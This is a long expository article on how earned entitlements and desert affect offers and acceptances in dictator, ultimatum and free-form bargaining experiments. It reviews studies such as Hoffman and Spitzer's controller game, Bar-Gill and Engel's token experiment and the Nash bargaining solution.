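# Earned Entitlements and Desert in Bargaining and Dictator Games

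## What an earned claim is and how the games test it

Research on earned entitlements studies how people divide money when one of them has done something to get it. The basic comparison involves two strangers dividing ten dollars. In one version, the money is a windfall from the experimenter, and a coin toss decides who proposes the division. In the other, one of them has earned the money by spending half an hour on a dull computer task. The sum and the rules for dividing it are the same in both versions. Many people split the windfall evenly, but when one party has worked for the money, people often propose and accept divisions that give the worker a larger share.

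In this literature, a claim is a stated demand for a share, which may be based on work, contribution, investment, ownership or an earlier promise. Economists have tested claims based on work since the early 1980s using a few games, and the conclusions they can draw depend a good deal on which game the participants played.

### The three games

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, makes a single decision: how to divide a sum between herself and a recipient, who must accept the division. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, tried the game on 161 psychology students at Cornell University, who could either keep $18 of a $20 sum and leave $2 to an anonymous classmate, or split it $10 each. About three quarters (122 students) chose the equal split. Having only two options contributed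 to this result, because a student who would have liked to keep $13 had to choose between looking greedy and giving half.

A common explanation, which *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) adopts, is that dictators know the social norm of an equal split and feel discomfort when they depart from it. The discomfort grows with the size of the departure and with the person's disposition to follow rules. Another explanation is that dictators dislike being seen as greedy. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, ran a version in which nobody, including the experimenters, could learn who had given what. Each dictator carried an envelope to a cardboard box at the back of the room and took out a mix of dollar bills and blank slips. A few envelopes had never held any money, so an envelope without money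 did not show that its dictator had kept everything. Two-thirds of the dictators left nothing, and only two of 36 left half of the ten dollars. A dictator's gift therefore shows what the giver thinks is right or wants to appear to think is right, and experimenters need special precautions to tell which. It gives no evidence about what the recipient would have accepted, because the recipient has no say in the split.

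The ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982, gives the recipient a way to refuse. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If both players cared only about money, the proposer would offer a token sum and the responder would take it. Kahneman and colleagues had students mark in advance which shares of $10, in steps of 50 cents, they would accept. Among psychology students who faced other psychology students, the average minimum they would accept was $2.59, and 58 percent would have turned down $1.50.

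Given those figures, even a self-interested proposer has reason to be generous. Offering $1.50 to such a group gives her a 42 percent chance of keeping $8.50, which is worth about $3.57 on average, while an equal split brings in $5 if everyone accepts half. In Hoffman and colleagues' formula, a self-interested proposer with M dollars to divide chooses the offer X that maximises u(M − X)F(X), where u is the value she puts on the money she keeps and F(X) is her estimate of the chance that the responder will accept X. A high offer can come from a sense of fairness or from the fear that the responder will reject a low one. The dictator game helps to separate these motives because the recipient cannot reject the offer, so F drops out of the formula.

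Responders' decisions are better evidence on acceptance, because rejecting an offer costs them real money. These decisions bear on what one may call subjective entitlement, the share that bargainers believe is rightfully theirs and are disposed to defend. They probably understate it, since someone who thinks she is due $5 may still take $3 rather than reject the offer and get nothing. The motive for a rejection can also be unclear. Kahneman and colleagues could not tell whether their students wanted to avoid taking part in an unfair deal or to punish the person who proposed it.

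Free-form bargaining has no fixed order of offers. The parties talk or type, making and withdrawing proposals, usually under a time limit. If they fail to agree, each receives a known payoff, called the disagreement point. The experimenter can watch people state their claims, respond to other people's claims and concede, and can count how often they fail to agree, but has less control over the interaction. Hoffman and colleagues share the common worry that participants bring all their social experience to face-to-face bargaining, so an equal split may reflect manners as much as justice.

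### Desert, entitlement and proportion

Everyday speech confuses two grounds for giving the worker more, desert and entitlement. Desert is being worthy of something because of what one did or contributed. An entitlement is a right to something under a rule or through its history, whether or not one deserves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of a grandfather who leaves his whole fortune to a rich and vicious grandchild and nothing to a poor and caring one. The law clearly entitles the vicious grandchild to the money, although the caring one deserves at least some of it. Likewise, an athlete who has trained for years may deserve a chance to compete, but she is not entitled to one if the organisers cancel the event and the rulebook has no provision for her.

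In the seventeenth century, John Locke traced property to labour. As Munzer (1991) summarises him in *The Acquisition of Property Rights*, a person who mixes labour with an unowned thing acquires a private right in it, provided there is "enough, and as good left in common for others". Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), rejected the idea of mixing but kept the idea that people own themselves and their labour, and therefore what their labour produces. In his historical theory, people are entitled only to what they justly acquired or received by a just transfer from someone entitled to it. The recipient of a transfer need not have made any effort, so an heir who has never worked is as fully entitled to a fortune as the person who made it.

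On that view, a dictator could argue that even a windfall is hers, since the experimenter owned the money and gave it to her. Many experiments leave it unclear who owns the money. Hoffman and colleagues noticed that the standard instructions describe the sum as "provisionally allocated" to each pair, which suggests that neither player has a clear right to it.

Munzer defends desert by labour, but only as one principle among several, limited by utility and equality. His opponent, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, doubts that individuals can impose duties on everybody else by their own unilateral acts. The same doubt applies in the laboratory, where a responder never agreed that her partner's quiz score should count. If she accepts a smaller share because of that score, she treats her partner's act as a reason that binds her too.

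In *Thou shalt not steal*, Faillo, Rizzolli and Tontrup compared claims based on legal ownership with claims based on effort. Dictators could give lottery scratchcards to another player or take them away, under full anonymity. In one treatment, the passive players had brought five of their own cards from home, so they clearly owned them. In the other, they had earned five cards in the laboratory by positioning 200 sliders on a screen. Dictators took many cards in both treatments, but significantly fewer from players who had worked for them. The cards from home may also have been bought with someone's wages, but in that case nobody in the room had seen the work.

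The usual answer to how much more the worker deserves is proportion. Aristotle held that a just distribution makes the ratio of reward to merit the same for everyone. The sociologist George Homans wrote the rule in 1961 as P₁/P₂ = R₁/R₂, where P is how high each person stands on the relevant measure and R is the reward. Also in the 1960s, the psychologist J. Stacy Adams proposed that a person finds an exchange equitable when O₁/I₁ = O₂/I₂, where O is what each party gets out of the exchange and I is what the person perceives each party to have put in. If one party solves 30 problems and the other 10, a proportional split of ten dollars gives them $7.50 and $2.50, while an equal split gives them $5 each.

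The arithmetic is easy once P is defined, but people do not define it consistently. Bar-Hillel (1992), in *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, reports a survey that asked people to divide goods such as twelve grapefruit between Jones and Smith. Most gave more to the man who needed more grapefruit. Only a minority divided the fruit in proportion to what each man believed about its nutritional value. When the two differed in taste, respondents who took account of it favoured the man who enjoyed grapefruit more. So respondents tended to give extra to a man who got less nutrition from the fruit, but less to a man who got less pleasure from it. Bar-Hillel concludes that it is very hard to make the general rule more specific without being ad hoc.

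### What a participant can earn

Experiments let people earn a role, an endowment or a share of joint output, and proportionality has a different bearing on each.

An earned role is a favourable position, such as first mover, that a participant wins in a contest. In Hoffman and colleagues' design, twelve participants answered ten questions on current events. The experimenters ranked them, gave the top six the proposer's role, and matched the first with the seventh, the second with the eighth and so on. They told everyone in the instructions that the winners had earned the right to the position. The ten dollars still came from the experimenters. Under the announced rule, a proposer who beat her partner by eight answers to six is entitled to go first, but the quiz gives no reason why she should have eight-fourteenths of the money.

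Hoffman and colleagues point out that assigning roles at random in the comparison group may not be neutral, since people know lotteries as a fair way to hand out hunting permits and basketball seats. Participants who think the experimenter is being fair to them may feel that they should be fair to each other. The lottery could therefore make them more generous, which would account for some of the gap between earned and random roles.

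An earned endowment is money that a participant worked for before the division, like the scratchcards in the slider task. If one party did all the work, the proportional split gives that party everything. When a dictator divides her own earnings, it is therefore hard to tell whether she keeps the ten dollars because she thinks she deserves them or because she wants them. An experimenter learns more about respect for work by having the recipient earn the money and the dictator divide it, because desert then conflicts with self-interest.

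In joint production, both parties create the sum through work or investment, and a split proportional to their contributions can be calculated and usually differs from half. *The origin of wealth matters* describes an ultimatum game in which players earned the stake by answering spelling questions under time pressure. An equal split was no longer the most common proposal. Proposals clustered around the players' relative earnings, and roughly half of the lower earners proposed to keep less than 50 percent. Neither greed nor a norm of equality would lead them to do that. The result fits a shared norm of proportionality, but the lower earners may not have held that norm themselves, because they may have feared that the higher earner would refuse an even split.

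### The Nash bargaining solution

A bargaining solution is a formal rule that selects one agreement from all the feasible ones. The best known is the work of the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, represents each possible agreement by a pair of utilities, numbers that express how much each party values it. The set S of all feasible pairs, together with the disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂), is the complete description of the problem. In the notation of Roth and Malouf, in *Shared information in bargaining*, the solution is the pair (x₁, x₂) in S that maximises

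(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂),

with neither party below its disagreement payoff. Nash set that payoff at zero for both, so that the product is simply u₁u₂.

He derived the product from a few conditions. The parties never settle on an agreement when another would give both of them more. If the problem looks the same from either side, they gain equally. Removing agreements they would not have chosen does not change their choice. And since utility has no natural unit, measuring one party's utility on a different scale does not change which agreement they choose.

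The proof first scales the utilities so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). Nash assumes that S is convex, meaning that any mixture of two feasible points is also feasible. No point of S can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because some mixture of such a point with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. S therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In that larger problem, symmetry and efficiency make (1, 1) the solution. Removing the extra points leaves the choice unchanged, so (1, 1) also solves the original problem.

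In Nash's example, two men, Bill and Jack, barter small possessions. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. Each man keeps his own things if they fail to trade, so the solution depends on who owns what, but not on how he came to own it. It is the same whether Bill carved the bat or found it in a ditch.

If the parties have M dollars to divide and each party's utility rises in step with the dollars received, the rule gives the first party (M + d₁ − d₂)/2. For ten dollars and a disagreement point of zero for both, that is $5 each, whether the money came from a coin toss or from half an hour of one party's work. If the worker could keep $4 of her earnings without an agreement, she would get $7. Her work affects the split only if it changes what the parties can agree on or what each gets without an agreement.

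An AI specification states what an AI system must, may and must not do. Its writers need a rule for combining the demands of developers, data providers, states and the public. Nash's rule would take account of who built the system or supplied its data only through payoffs and fallbacks. If people reject settlements that leave out earned claims, they may be more likely to accept a rule that takes those claims as inputs.

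The theory's claim that history is irrelevant also makes it testable by experiment. An experimenter can hold the sum, the rules and the disagreement point fixed and vary only how the parties came to their positions. If the settlements change, something other than S and d has changed them. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) observed that much of game theory assumes a game's structural description contains all the information relevant to rational play, and that bargaining experiments had already found effects of information outside that description.

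Nash's defenders reply that utilities are not dollars. A person who hates to take a worker's money has different utilities from one who does not mind, so history can enter through S after all. This is correct, but unless the theorist can say beforehand how much effort adds to or subtracts from each party's utility, the theory can accommodate almost any division and predicts none. The experiments can, however, refute the version people can actually calculate with, in which utility follows money. That version leaves out how an entitlement was allocated. Hoffman and Spitzer (1983), in *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness*, set out to test whether the method of allocation affects how fair people think it is to regard the entitlement as a right.

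## Face-to-face bargaining over a right to decide: Hoffman and Spitzer

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer took up this question after a surprising result in their experiment on a theorem from law and economics. They had tossed a coin to give one student in each pair a valuable right, and many winners did not use it.

### The Coase theorem

The theorem is named after the economist Ronald Coase, who in 1960 examined what happens when one person's activity harms another and the two can bargain about it. Suppose the barking from a kennel keeps a neighbour awake. Running the kennel is worth $300 a month to its owner, and quiet is worth $500 a month to the neighbour. If the law allows the barking, the neighbour can pay the owner between $300 and $500 a month to close. If the law gives the neighbour a right to quiet, the owner would have to offer at least $500 a month to keep the dogs, which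 is more than the kennel is worth to him. The kennel closes in both cases, and the law determines only whether the neighbour has to pay the owner.

Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, list five conditions for this result: perfect property rights, perfectly enforceable contracts, no transaction costs, valuations that both sides know, and rational parties. Under those conditions, the initial allocation of a right affects how much each party gets, but not whether they reach the efficient outcome, which has the largest total payoff. A self-interested holder of the right should also get at least as much from the bargain as she could have had without bargaining.

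### The controller's choice

Hoffman and Spitzer (1982), in *The Coase Theorem*, turned the problem into a game for two students, A and B. A coin toss made one of them the "controller", who could choose a number from a chart. The experimenters then paid both students the amounts beside that number. One of the charts, which McAdams (1998) reproduces in a review of experiments in law and economics, had these payoffs (the totals are added here):

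| Number | A receives | B receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $12 | $12 |
| 1 | $4 | $10 | $14 |
| 2 | $6 | $6 | $12 |
| 3 | $8 | $4 | $12 |
| 4 | $9 | $2 | $11 |
| 5 | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| 6 | $11 | $0 | $11 |

The students sat together and could talk. The instructions told them that the other student could try to influence the controller and could offer to pay the controller part of his or her own earnings. If they signed an agreement form, the experimenters would pay them according to its terms. The controller could also choose alone.

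Suppose B is the controller. If she chooses alone, she picks number 0, which gives her $12 and A nothing. Number 1 produces $14 in total but pays B only $10, so she has a reason to choose it only if A hands over at least $2 of his $4. The disagreement point is $12 for B and zero for A, and they have $2 to gain by agreeing. Nash's formula gives B (14 + 12 − 0)/2 = $13 and A $1, which they can reach by choosing number 1 and having A pay B $3.

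For an equal split, B must instead pay A $3 out of her $10, leaving each with $7. That is $5 less than B could have had by choosing number 0 without bargaining. When A is the controller, his fallback is $11 and the Nash solution gives him $12.50. An equal split gives him $4 less than his fallback.

Unlike a proposer in an ultimatum game, the controller has little to fear from a refusal. If an offended partner declines to sign, the controller loses only the dollar or so that she would have gained from a deal. A controller who agrees to take $7 probably thinks it right, or finds it awkward to demand more from someone sitting across the table.

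Most pairs reached the efficient outcome, as the theorem predicts. According to McAdams, students who both saw the whole chart reached the largest total in 23 of 24 decisions, as did 19 of 20 pairs in which each student saw only his or her own payoffs. The 1982 experiment had no comparison group that could not make side payments. Harrison and McKee (1985) added one in *Experimental Evaluation of the Coase Theorem*, which used a very similar design. Without side payments, none of their 12 decisions produced the largest total, compared with 15 of 17 when they allowed side payments and kept a single controller.

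Hoffman and Spitzer later found that bargaining was still efficient in larger groups and with more unusual goods. In 1986 they observed 445 decisions by groups of up to twenty people, and 93 percent produced the largest total payoff. The following year, with Don Coursey, they offered pairs an outcome that paid B an extra $20 if A would hold a very bitter liquid in his mouth for twenty seconds. When A had the right to refuse, 16 of 18 pairs still agreed that he would do it.

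In the 1982 study, more than half of the 114 bargains across all conditions ended within a dollar of an even split. More controllers split the money evenly than received at least what they could have taken alone. McAdams concludes that the entitlement affected wealth less than one would expect.

### Twelve of twelve

The case of two students who both saw the full chart became the standard comparison for later work on earned rights. Its results need some care because the 24 decisions combine pairs who bargained once with pairs who bargained twice. Five of the 12 decisions from pairs who bargained once were equal splits, compared with all 12 from the six pairs who bargained twice.

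Later papers often cite only the pairs who met twice. Hoffman and colleagues write that "12 out of 12 pairs" divided the $14 evenly. That figure counts each of the six pairs twice and leaves out the pairs who met once, most of whom did not split equally.

People who know they will bargain again have a practical reason to share, because a controller who gives up $5 now may want the favour returned. That reason no longer applied at the last meeting, yet all six pairs still split equally. By then they had a precedent, and a controller who broke it would have had to explain herself to someone who had just shared with her. A pair's second decision is therefore not independent evidence of what people think a coin toss entitles them to.

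The one-off decisions are the better baseline for comparison with later experiments in which strangers bargain once. Participants split equally in 42 percent of them, compared with 71 percent of all 24 decisions. Using 100 percent as the baseline would greatly overstate the effect of any later change in the procedure.

### Earning the right to decide

Hoffman and Spitzer suspected that controllers shared because a coin toss had given them the role. Winning a toss is luck, so many controllers may have felt that they didn't deserve to profit from it. In 1985 they reran the experiment, choosing some controllers by a coin toss and others by a game of Nim. Under each method, they told some pairs, but not others, that the winner had "earned" the right to be controller, which made four groups in all.

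In Nim, two players take turns removing objects. In one simple version, each player takes one, two or three matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player who always leaves a multiple of four cannot lose. A little insight or prior knowledge helps a player win, but the game involves nothing one would normally call labour. Pairs were random, so a controller had shown only that she could beat one particular opponent.

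Hoffman and Spitzer used the four groups to test theories of justice by what people did, reasoning that people who hold a theory about entitlements tend to act on it. An egalitarian controller thinks that neither a coin toss nor a parlour game makes her more worthy of the money than her partner, so she should split it equally in all four groups. A controller who treats the right as a rule of the game, to be used for her own gain, should insist on at least her fallback in all four. Under Locke's labour theory, a controller who won the parlour game should claim the full value of the position, and one who won the toss should be readier to share.

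McAdams reports that 61 percent of bargains were nearly even in the two groups, combined, that did not hear the word "earned". One of these groups chose the controller by coin toss and the other by a game of Nim. The share was 50 percent when a coin toss chose the controller and the experimenters said she had earned the right, and 32 percent when she had won at Nim and they told her the same. The wording had a statistically significant effect on the division, and the selection method had a weakly significant effect.

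For the group with both contest and wording, Hoffman and colleagues use a stricter count and report that 4 of 22 pairs split exactly equally, with controllers taking $12.52 on average. That average is hard to reconcile with the 32 percent, although it appears to support the theory because it falls between the $12 a controller could secure alone and Nash's $13. Of 22 pairs, 32 percent is seven. If the pairs were dividing $14, as in 1982, and seven controllers took at most $8, the average could not have exceeded $12.09 even if the other fifteen had taken everything. The two sources agree that equal splits became much less common, but the average is a doubtful guide to how much the controllers' earnings rose.

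The size of the effect again depends on the baseline. Earning the right nearly abolished equal division if the rate of 4 in 22 is compared with "12 out of 12". Compared with the strangers of 1982, equal splits fell from 42 percent to 18 percent, and with so few pairs a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.22). The case for an effect therefore rests on the comparison within the 1985 experiment, where near-equal splits fell from 61 percent to 32 percent. That is a sizeable drop, but about a third of the controllers who had won the game and been told they had earned their position still split the money roughly evenly.

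### Legitimacy or obedience

One reading of these results is that people accept a strong disagreement point as legitimate when it has been earned. Every controller could take about $12 without an agreement. A controller who won a coin toss hesitates to use that power, and her partner feels free to ask her not to. If she won a contest instead, both accept that the power is hers and bargain only over the extra $2 from agreeing. On this reading, theories such as Nash's describe bargaining rather well once both parties believe the controller is entitled to her disagreement point.

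The students may instead have done what they thought the experimenter wanted. An experimenter who announces that the winner has "earned" the right strongly hints at how the winner should behave. Hoffman and colleagues, who used the same wording in their contest, concede that participants can interpret it as a demand by the experimenter, but they also regard it as a crucial part of the treatment.

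The group that heard the wording after a coin toss helps to separate desert from obedience. Those controllers had earned nothing, so a strict Lockean would expect them to behave like any other winners of a toss. If controllers were simply obeying the wording, they should have behaved like the winners at Nim who heard the same words. Their rate of near-equal splits was 50 percent, between 61 percent in the groups without the wording and 32 percent in the group with both the wording and the contest. The words alone may have had some effect. But among pairs who all heard them, replacing the coin with a contest lowered the rate by 18 points, which obedience to the wording cannot easily explain. A defender of the obedience reading could answer that students take the word "earned" seriously after a contest but find it slightly absurd after a toss.

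The contest probably had much less effect without the wording. If the two groups that did not hear it were equal in size, the winners of the toss would have needed a rate of 90 percent for the rate among Nim winners to be as low as 32 percent. That is far above the rate among strangers in 1982. Winning a parlour game therefore seems to have persuaded people that the winner should have the money only when someone in authority also said that the win counted.

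This need not make the result an artefact. Winning a contest gives the winner some basis for desert, though a weak one when the contest is Nim. The announcement gives her an entitlement because the experimenter makes the rules in the laboratory. Entitlements outside the laboratory also depend on announcements by courts, employers and legislatures, and people defer to those too. But the experiment cannot support the stronger claim that participants found the winner deserving by their own standards.

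The wording may also have given controllers an excuse to ask for more. Students who bargain in front of an experimenter may share partly to avoid looking greedy, and a controller who wants $12 may be less embarrassed to ask for it after being told that she has earned her position. Her partner has read the same instructions and may ask for less. The final division does not show whether controllers asked for more or their partners asked for less.

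### Controllers who had earned nothing

Harrison and McKee found two ways to make controllers use their power without having them earn it. They chose every controller by coin toss. When the gain from cooperation was $1, 9 of 15 decisions led to what McAdams calls altruistic divisions, compared with 1 of 9 when it was $2. The second figure rests on very few decisions. The size of the gain also cannot fully explain Hoffman and Spitzer's equal splits, because the gain in their chart was also $2 when B was the controller.

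The other way was to give participants practice. Harrison and McKee had some of them first bargain under joint control, where both had to agree on a number and failure to agree left them with either a random payoff or nothing. When one of these participants later became sole controller, he or she received at least the full value of acting alone in 13 of 17 bargains. Bargaining without a safe fallback may have helped them notice the value of having one. In the 1985 experiment, playing for the position and reading about the "right" may likewise have drawn the controllers' attention to a power that winners of a coin toss had overlooked. If so, some of the 1982 controllers shared because they had not thought through their position, and their generosity is weaker evidence of a concern for justice than it seems.

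Inattention cannot be the whole explanation, because bargainers also underuse their position when they have worked for it. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had participants earn their disagreement payoffs, and the participants still responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts. About a quarter of the time, one party's disagreement payoff exceeded half the sum available, so that party, like Hoffman and Spitzer's controller, would lose money by splitting equally. Feltovich (2019), in *Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?*, notes that people have also exploited their position less than predicted in a wide range of other bargaining experiments, most of which assigned positions at random. Reluctance to profit from luck would account for that pattern, but it would not explain why participants who earned their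 payoffs behaved similarly.

Even an unearned entitlement can affect bargaining. McAdams describes a 1988 experiment by the legal scholar Stewart Schwab, in which students negotiated a labour contract as union or management, with their results counting towards a course grade. One clause concerned the firm's right to move work to a non-union plant. Schwab told some pairs that the firm had this right by default, and others that it did not. The pairs could agree to change the default, so in theory it should not have affected how they divided the gains. Yet when it favoured the union, union negotiators obtained significantly better contracts overall and management did worse, as if the side without the right had to buy it.

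Schwab's students knew their starting point was a legal rule, whereas nobody told Hoffman and Spitzer's controllers that the law gave them anything. McAdams considers this a weakness of the controller design. He suggests telling one student to imagine that she owns a noisy, smelly kennel and has a legal right to run it as she likes, which might stir feelings that a chart of numbers does not. Some people might refuse on principle to pay a polluter to stop, even when both sides would gain from the deal.

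The setting may affect which idea of fairness people apply. At least two are possible in the controller game. An equal division of the whole $14 gives each person $7, while an equal division of the $2 gain gives one person $13 and the other $1. In *The Impact of Fairness on Bargaining Behaviour*, Burrows and Loomes (1994) designed an experiment to test whether the relative weight of different notions of fairness varies with the bargaining environment. In Hoffman and Spitzer's data, a contest and a sentence in the instructions appear to have shifted that weight from dividing the whole sum equally towards dividing only the gain equally.

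### Earned goods without legal protection

In the contest version of the controller game, the person who had earned the right to decide also had the power, because without a deal she got about $12 and her partner got nothing. The experiment therefore cannot show how much an earned claim is worth to someone with no power to enforce it. Bar-Gill and Engel came close to testing that case in an experiment at the University of Hamburg, in which students bargained anonymously by computer.

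Each pair consisted of a player H, who could sell a token to the experimenter for 30 units of currency, and a player L, to whom the token was worth nothing. Both had 40 units to spend. In the baseline treatment, L owned the token and made H a take-it-or-leave-it offer to sell it. In the "Take" treatment, H held the token from the start but had no enforceable right to it. L named a price for leaving the token alone, and if H refused to pay, L could take it. For rational players who care only about money, the two situations are equivalent, and L should ask for almost 30 units in both.

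Bar-Gill and Engel expected real people to see a difference. They wrote the most that H would pay as

R = v − x − y,

where v is the value of the token to her, x is her dislike of an unfair deal, and y is her reluctance to pay for something she already has. In the baseline, y is zero. In the Take treatment it should lower the price that H will accept and, because L has to guess one more quantity, make failed bargains more common.

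Neither happened. L asked for 20.97 units on average in the baseline and 19.97 in the Take treatment, and H accepted in 28 of 36 pairs in each treatment. The experimenters could have missed a small effect with samples of that size, but probably not one larger than about 0.6 standard deviations. L had good reason to ask for much less than 30 in both treatments, because H usually rejected demands above 20.

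An obvious objection is that H had no more claim to the token than L did, because the experimenter had just given it away. Bar-Gill and Engel therefore made the initial holder earn it by counting the ones in ten tables of a hundred digits each, a task they describe as simple but annoying. In the baseline, where L now earned the token before selling it, the average price was 20.78 units, almost the same as when L had received it free. Unlike the winners at Nim, owners who had earned their position did not ask for more. But L had nothing like the controller's $12 to fall back on. If H refused to buy, L was left with a worthless token, so asking for more was risky however hard L had worked.

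In the Take treatment, H earned the token by counting, but L could take it. L demanded 19.52 units on average, only slightly less than the 19.97 L demanded when H got the token without earning it. H accepted in 64 percent of pairs, compared with 83 percent when L had earned and owned the token. The lower rate could reflect H's resentment at paying to keep what she had earned, but the difference was only weakly significant, and the experimenters are reluctant to draw much from it.

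Language also mattered in another treatment, where the instructions described taking the token as stealing. This wording made no difference to the price when H had received the token free; the average was 20.00 units. When H had worked for the token, L asked for 17.91 under this wording, significantly less than the 20.78 that L asked after earning the token and owning it outright. Neither the work nor the wording had much effect alone. As with Nim and the statement about earning, the division changed most when a participant had done something and the instructions also included a statement of how to regard it.

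Participants showed little respect for possession in any case. In a separate game after the main experiment, 102 of 108 took a token worth 20 units from the person who held it. When bargaining failed in the Take treatments, L took the token in 27 of 39 cases, although it was worth nothing to L. Bar-Gill and Engel interpret this as punishment for rejecting the offer, so some people with no claim to the token were apparently annoyed that its holder would not pay them not to take it.

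Even in the treatment most favourable to the worker, L demanded about 60 percent of the token's value, and H agreed in 26 of 33 pairs. The price was about two units out of thirty lower than in the same treatment when H had not worked.

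## Ultimatum games: does an earned role change what is offered and accepted?

In Hoffman and Spitzer's 1985 experiment, the controller was guaranteed about $12 even if her partner objected to her demand. A proposer who wins her role in an ultimatum game has no such guarantee, because the responder can reject her offer. Winning protects her only if responders respect the win, so the game tests what people will accept as well as what they ask for. Hoffman and colleagues designed their quiz to adapt the 1985 contest to the ultimatum game.

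### Winning the role and naming a price

In the contest sessions, participants received 25 cents for each correct quiz answer, and the faster of two people with the same score ranked higher. The instructions said that the winners had earned their role and that "making the proposal is a definite advantage in this experiment". The comparison sessions had no quiz. The experimenters assigned those roles at random but never used the word "random", so participants could only have guessed that there had been a lottery. This weakens the experimenters' suggestion that a lottery puts people in a sharing mood.

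The experimenters also varied how they described the task, without changing the underlying game. In the "divide $10" version, person A proposed how much each person would receive. In the exchange version, a seller named a price and a buyer decided whether to buy. At a price of $8, the seller made $8 and the buyer $2, and if the buyer refused, both got nothing.

Vernon Smith, one of the four experimenters, later gave the average offers from the published data in his 2002 Nobel lecture. They appear in Smith (2017) as percentages of the ten dollars:

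| Description of the task | Random role | Role earned in the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| "Divide $10" | 43.7% | 36.2% |
| Buyer and seller | 37.1% | 30.8% |

The contest lowered the average offer by 7.5 percentage points in the first version and 6.3 points in the second, or roughly 60 to 75 cents.

For the 1991 working paper, Hoffman and colleagues compared the groups with the Epps–Singleton test, which detects differences in the spread and shape of the offers as well as in their average. The contest had a significant effect under "divide $10" (p = 0.04) but not in the exchange version (p = 0.21). Offers dropped by similar amounts in both versions, and with only about two dozen pairs per group, chance could easily make one drop significant and the other not. The results therefore don't show that the contest works only under "divide $10". Combining the two p-values by Fisher's method gives about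 0.05, which is suggestive evidence of a modest effect.

When roles were assigned at random, calling the proposer a seller lowered the average offer by 6.6 points (p = 0.03), almost as much as the quiz did, although the seller had done nothing to earn the position. Smith suggests that buyers "in our culture" may accept a seller's right to move first by quoting a price. If so, the quiz may have worked similarly, by leading both players to accept the winner's right to set the terms without believing that the winner deserved more money.

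The two changes together lowered offers substantially. More than 85 percent of proposers offered at least $4 when roles were assigned at random and the task was to divide $10. Fewer than 45 percent did so when they were sellers who had won the quiz. Hoffman and colleagues report p = 0.00 for the difference.

### Expectations and the taste for fairness

A proposer who has won a quiz may offer less because she feels entitled to more, or because she expects the responder to settle for less. The dictator game removes the second reason. Hoffman and colleagues turned their exchange version of the ultimatum game into a dictator game by having the buyer commit in advance to buy at any price. Earning the seller's role in the quiz lowered offers here too (p = 0.01). Of the sellers who had won the quiz, more than a fifth gave $3 or $4, but only 4 percent gave $4 and none gave $5.

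Hoffman and colleagues still attribute most of the giving to expectations. A dictator in an ordinary experiment may wonder whether the experimenter will invite her back, which experiments he will choose her for, and whether he will think her greedy. They define a property right as a guarantee against reprisal. On their account, someone who has publicly earned the right to an advantage has less reason to fear punishment or disapproval for using it.

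The double-blind sessions tested the account by also hiding each decision from the experimenter. In these sessions, 84 percent of the dictators left a dollar or less. Only four of 36 left $3 or more, including an "enigmatic" participant who left $9. Offers were significantly lower than in every other treatment except the one in which dictators had won the quiz and acted as sellers (p = 0.09). Smith reports an average gift of 10.5 percent in the second of two versions of the double-blind procedure. The average was 23.3 percent in the ordinary dictator games of Forsythe, Horowitz, Savin and Sefton, whose instructions the "divide $10" version copied.

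Hoffman and colleagues conclude that people give in return for the esteem and help of others. They predict that people will rarely give gifts that even their family and friends never hear about, and observe that churches pass the collection plate in public. They also quote the ethnologist Diamond Jenness, who found a year's earnings in fox skins hanging unguarded beside an empty cabin in the Arctic. Jenness thought the skins were safe because, in so small a population, everyone knew who was living where and a thief had little chance of escaping detection.

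The double-blind result is good evidence that many dictators give because others can see what they do. Such an elaborate procedure for hiding their choices may suggest to dictators that the experimenter expects them to keep the money, but even then the ordinary level of giving would not reflect a firm private taste for equality. The result is weaker evidence about the quiz, because no double-blind dictator had taken it. If the quiz only helps dictators justify small gifts to the experimenter, it should make no difference when he cannot see their choices. If it changes what they think they deserve, it should lower gifts further, although two-thirds of double-blind dictators already gave nothing, so gifts could not fall much.

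The expectations account explains responders' behavior less well than proposers'. A proposer who offers $4 because she thinks her partner would refuse $1 need not care about fairness herself, but her belief is correct only if some responders do refuse $1. A responder who refuses $1 from a stranger she will not meet again must care about something other than money, so expectations can explain proposers' generosity only if some responders have such a motive.

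A follow-up experiment supports the account's claim about proposers. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (2000), in *The Impact of Exchange Context on the Activation of Equity*, prompted sellers to consider what choices their buyers would make. Offers rose significantly, although a seller who reasons as game theory assumes should offer less after the prompt, because she will notice that the buyer gains from buying at any price below $10. Hoffman and colleagues infer that the prompt made sellers think of the buyer as someone who might punish them.

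### What responders turned down

If both players accept that the quiz winner has a right to more, responders should reject fewer low offers. The overall rejection rate is a poor measure of this because the offers changed too. Smith reports that responders rejected 8.3 percent of offers when roles were random and the task was to divide ten dollars, and 12.5 percent when the proposer was a seller who had won the quiz. With 24 pairs in each group, rejections rose only from two to three, although the average offer fell from $4.37 to $3.08.

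Responders may have applied their usual standard here, even though this looks like deference to the winner. Many of Kahneman and colleagues' psychology students would have accepted $3.08 without having heard of any contest.

Raising the stakes to $100 produced a few offers low enough to show how responders react to small shares. *On Expectations and the Monetary Stakes in Ultimatum Games* (Smith, 2009) compares 50 pairs who played for $100 with 48 pairs who had played for $10. When roles were random, proposers offered 44.4 percent of the $100 on average, and one of 27 responders refused. When proposers earned the role in a quiz and the game was worded as an exchange, the average offer fell to 27.8 percent and five of 23 responders refused. Four of these proposers offered $10, and three of those offers were refused, as was one of $30.

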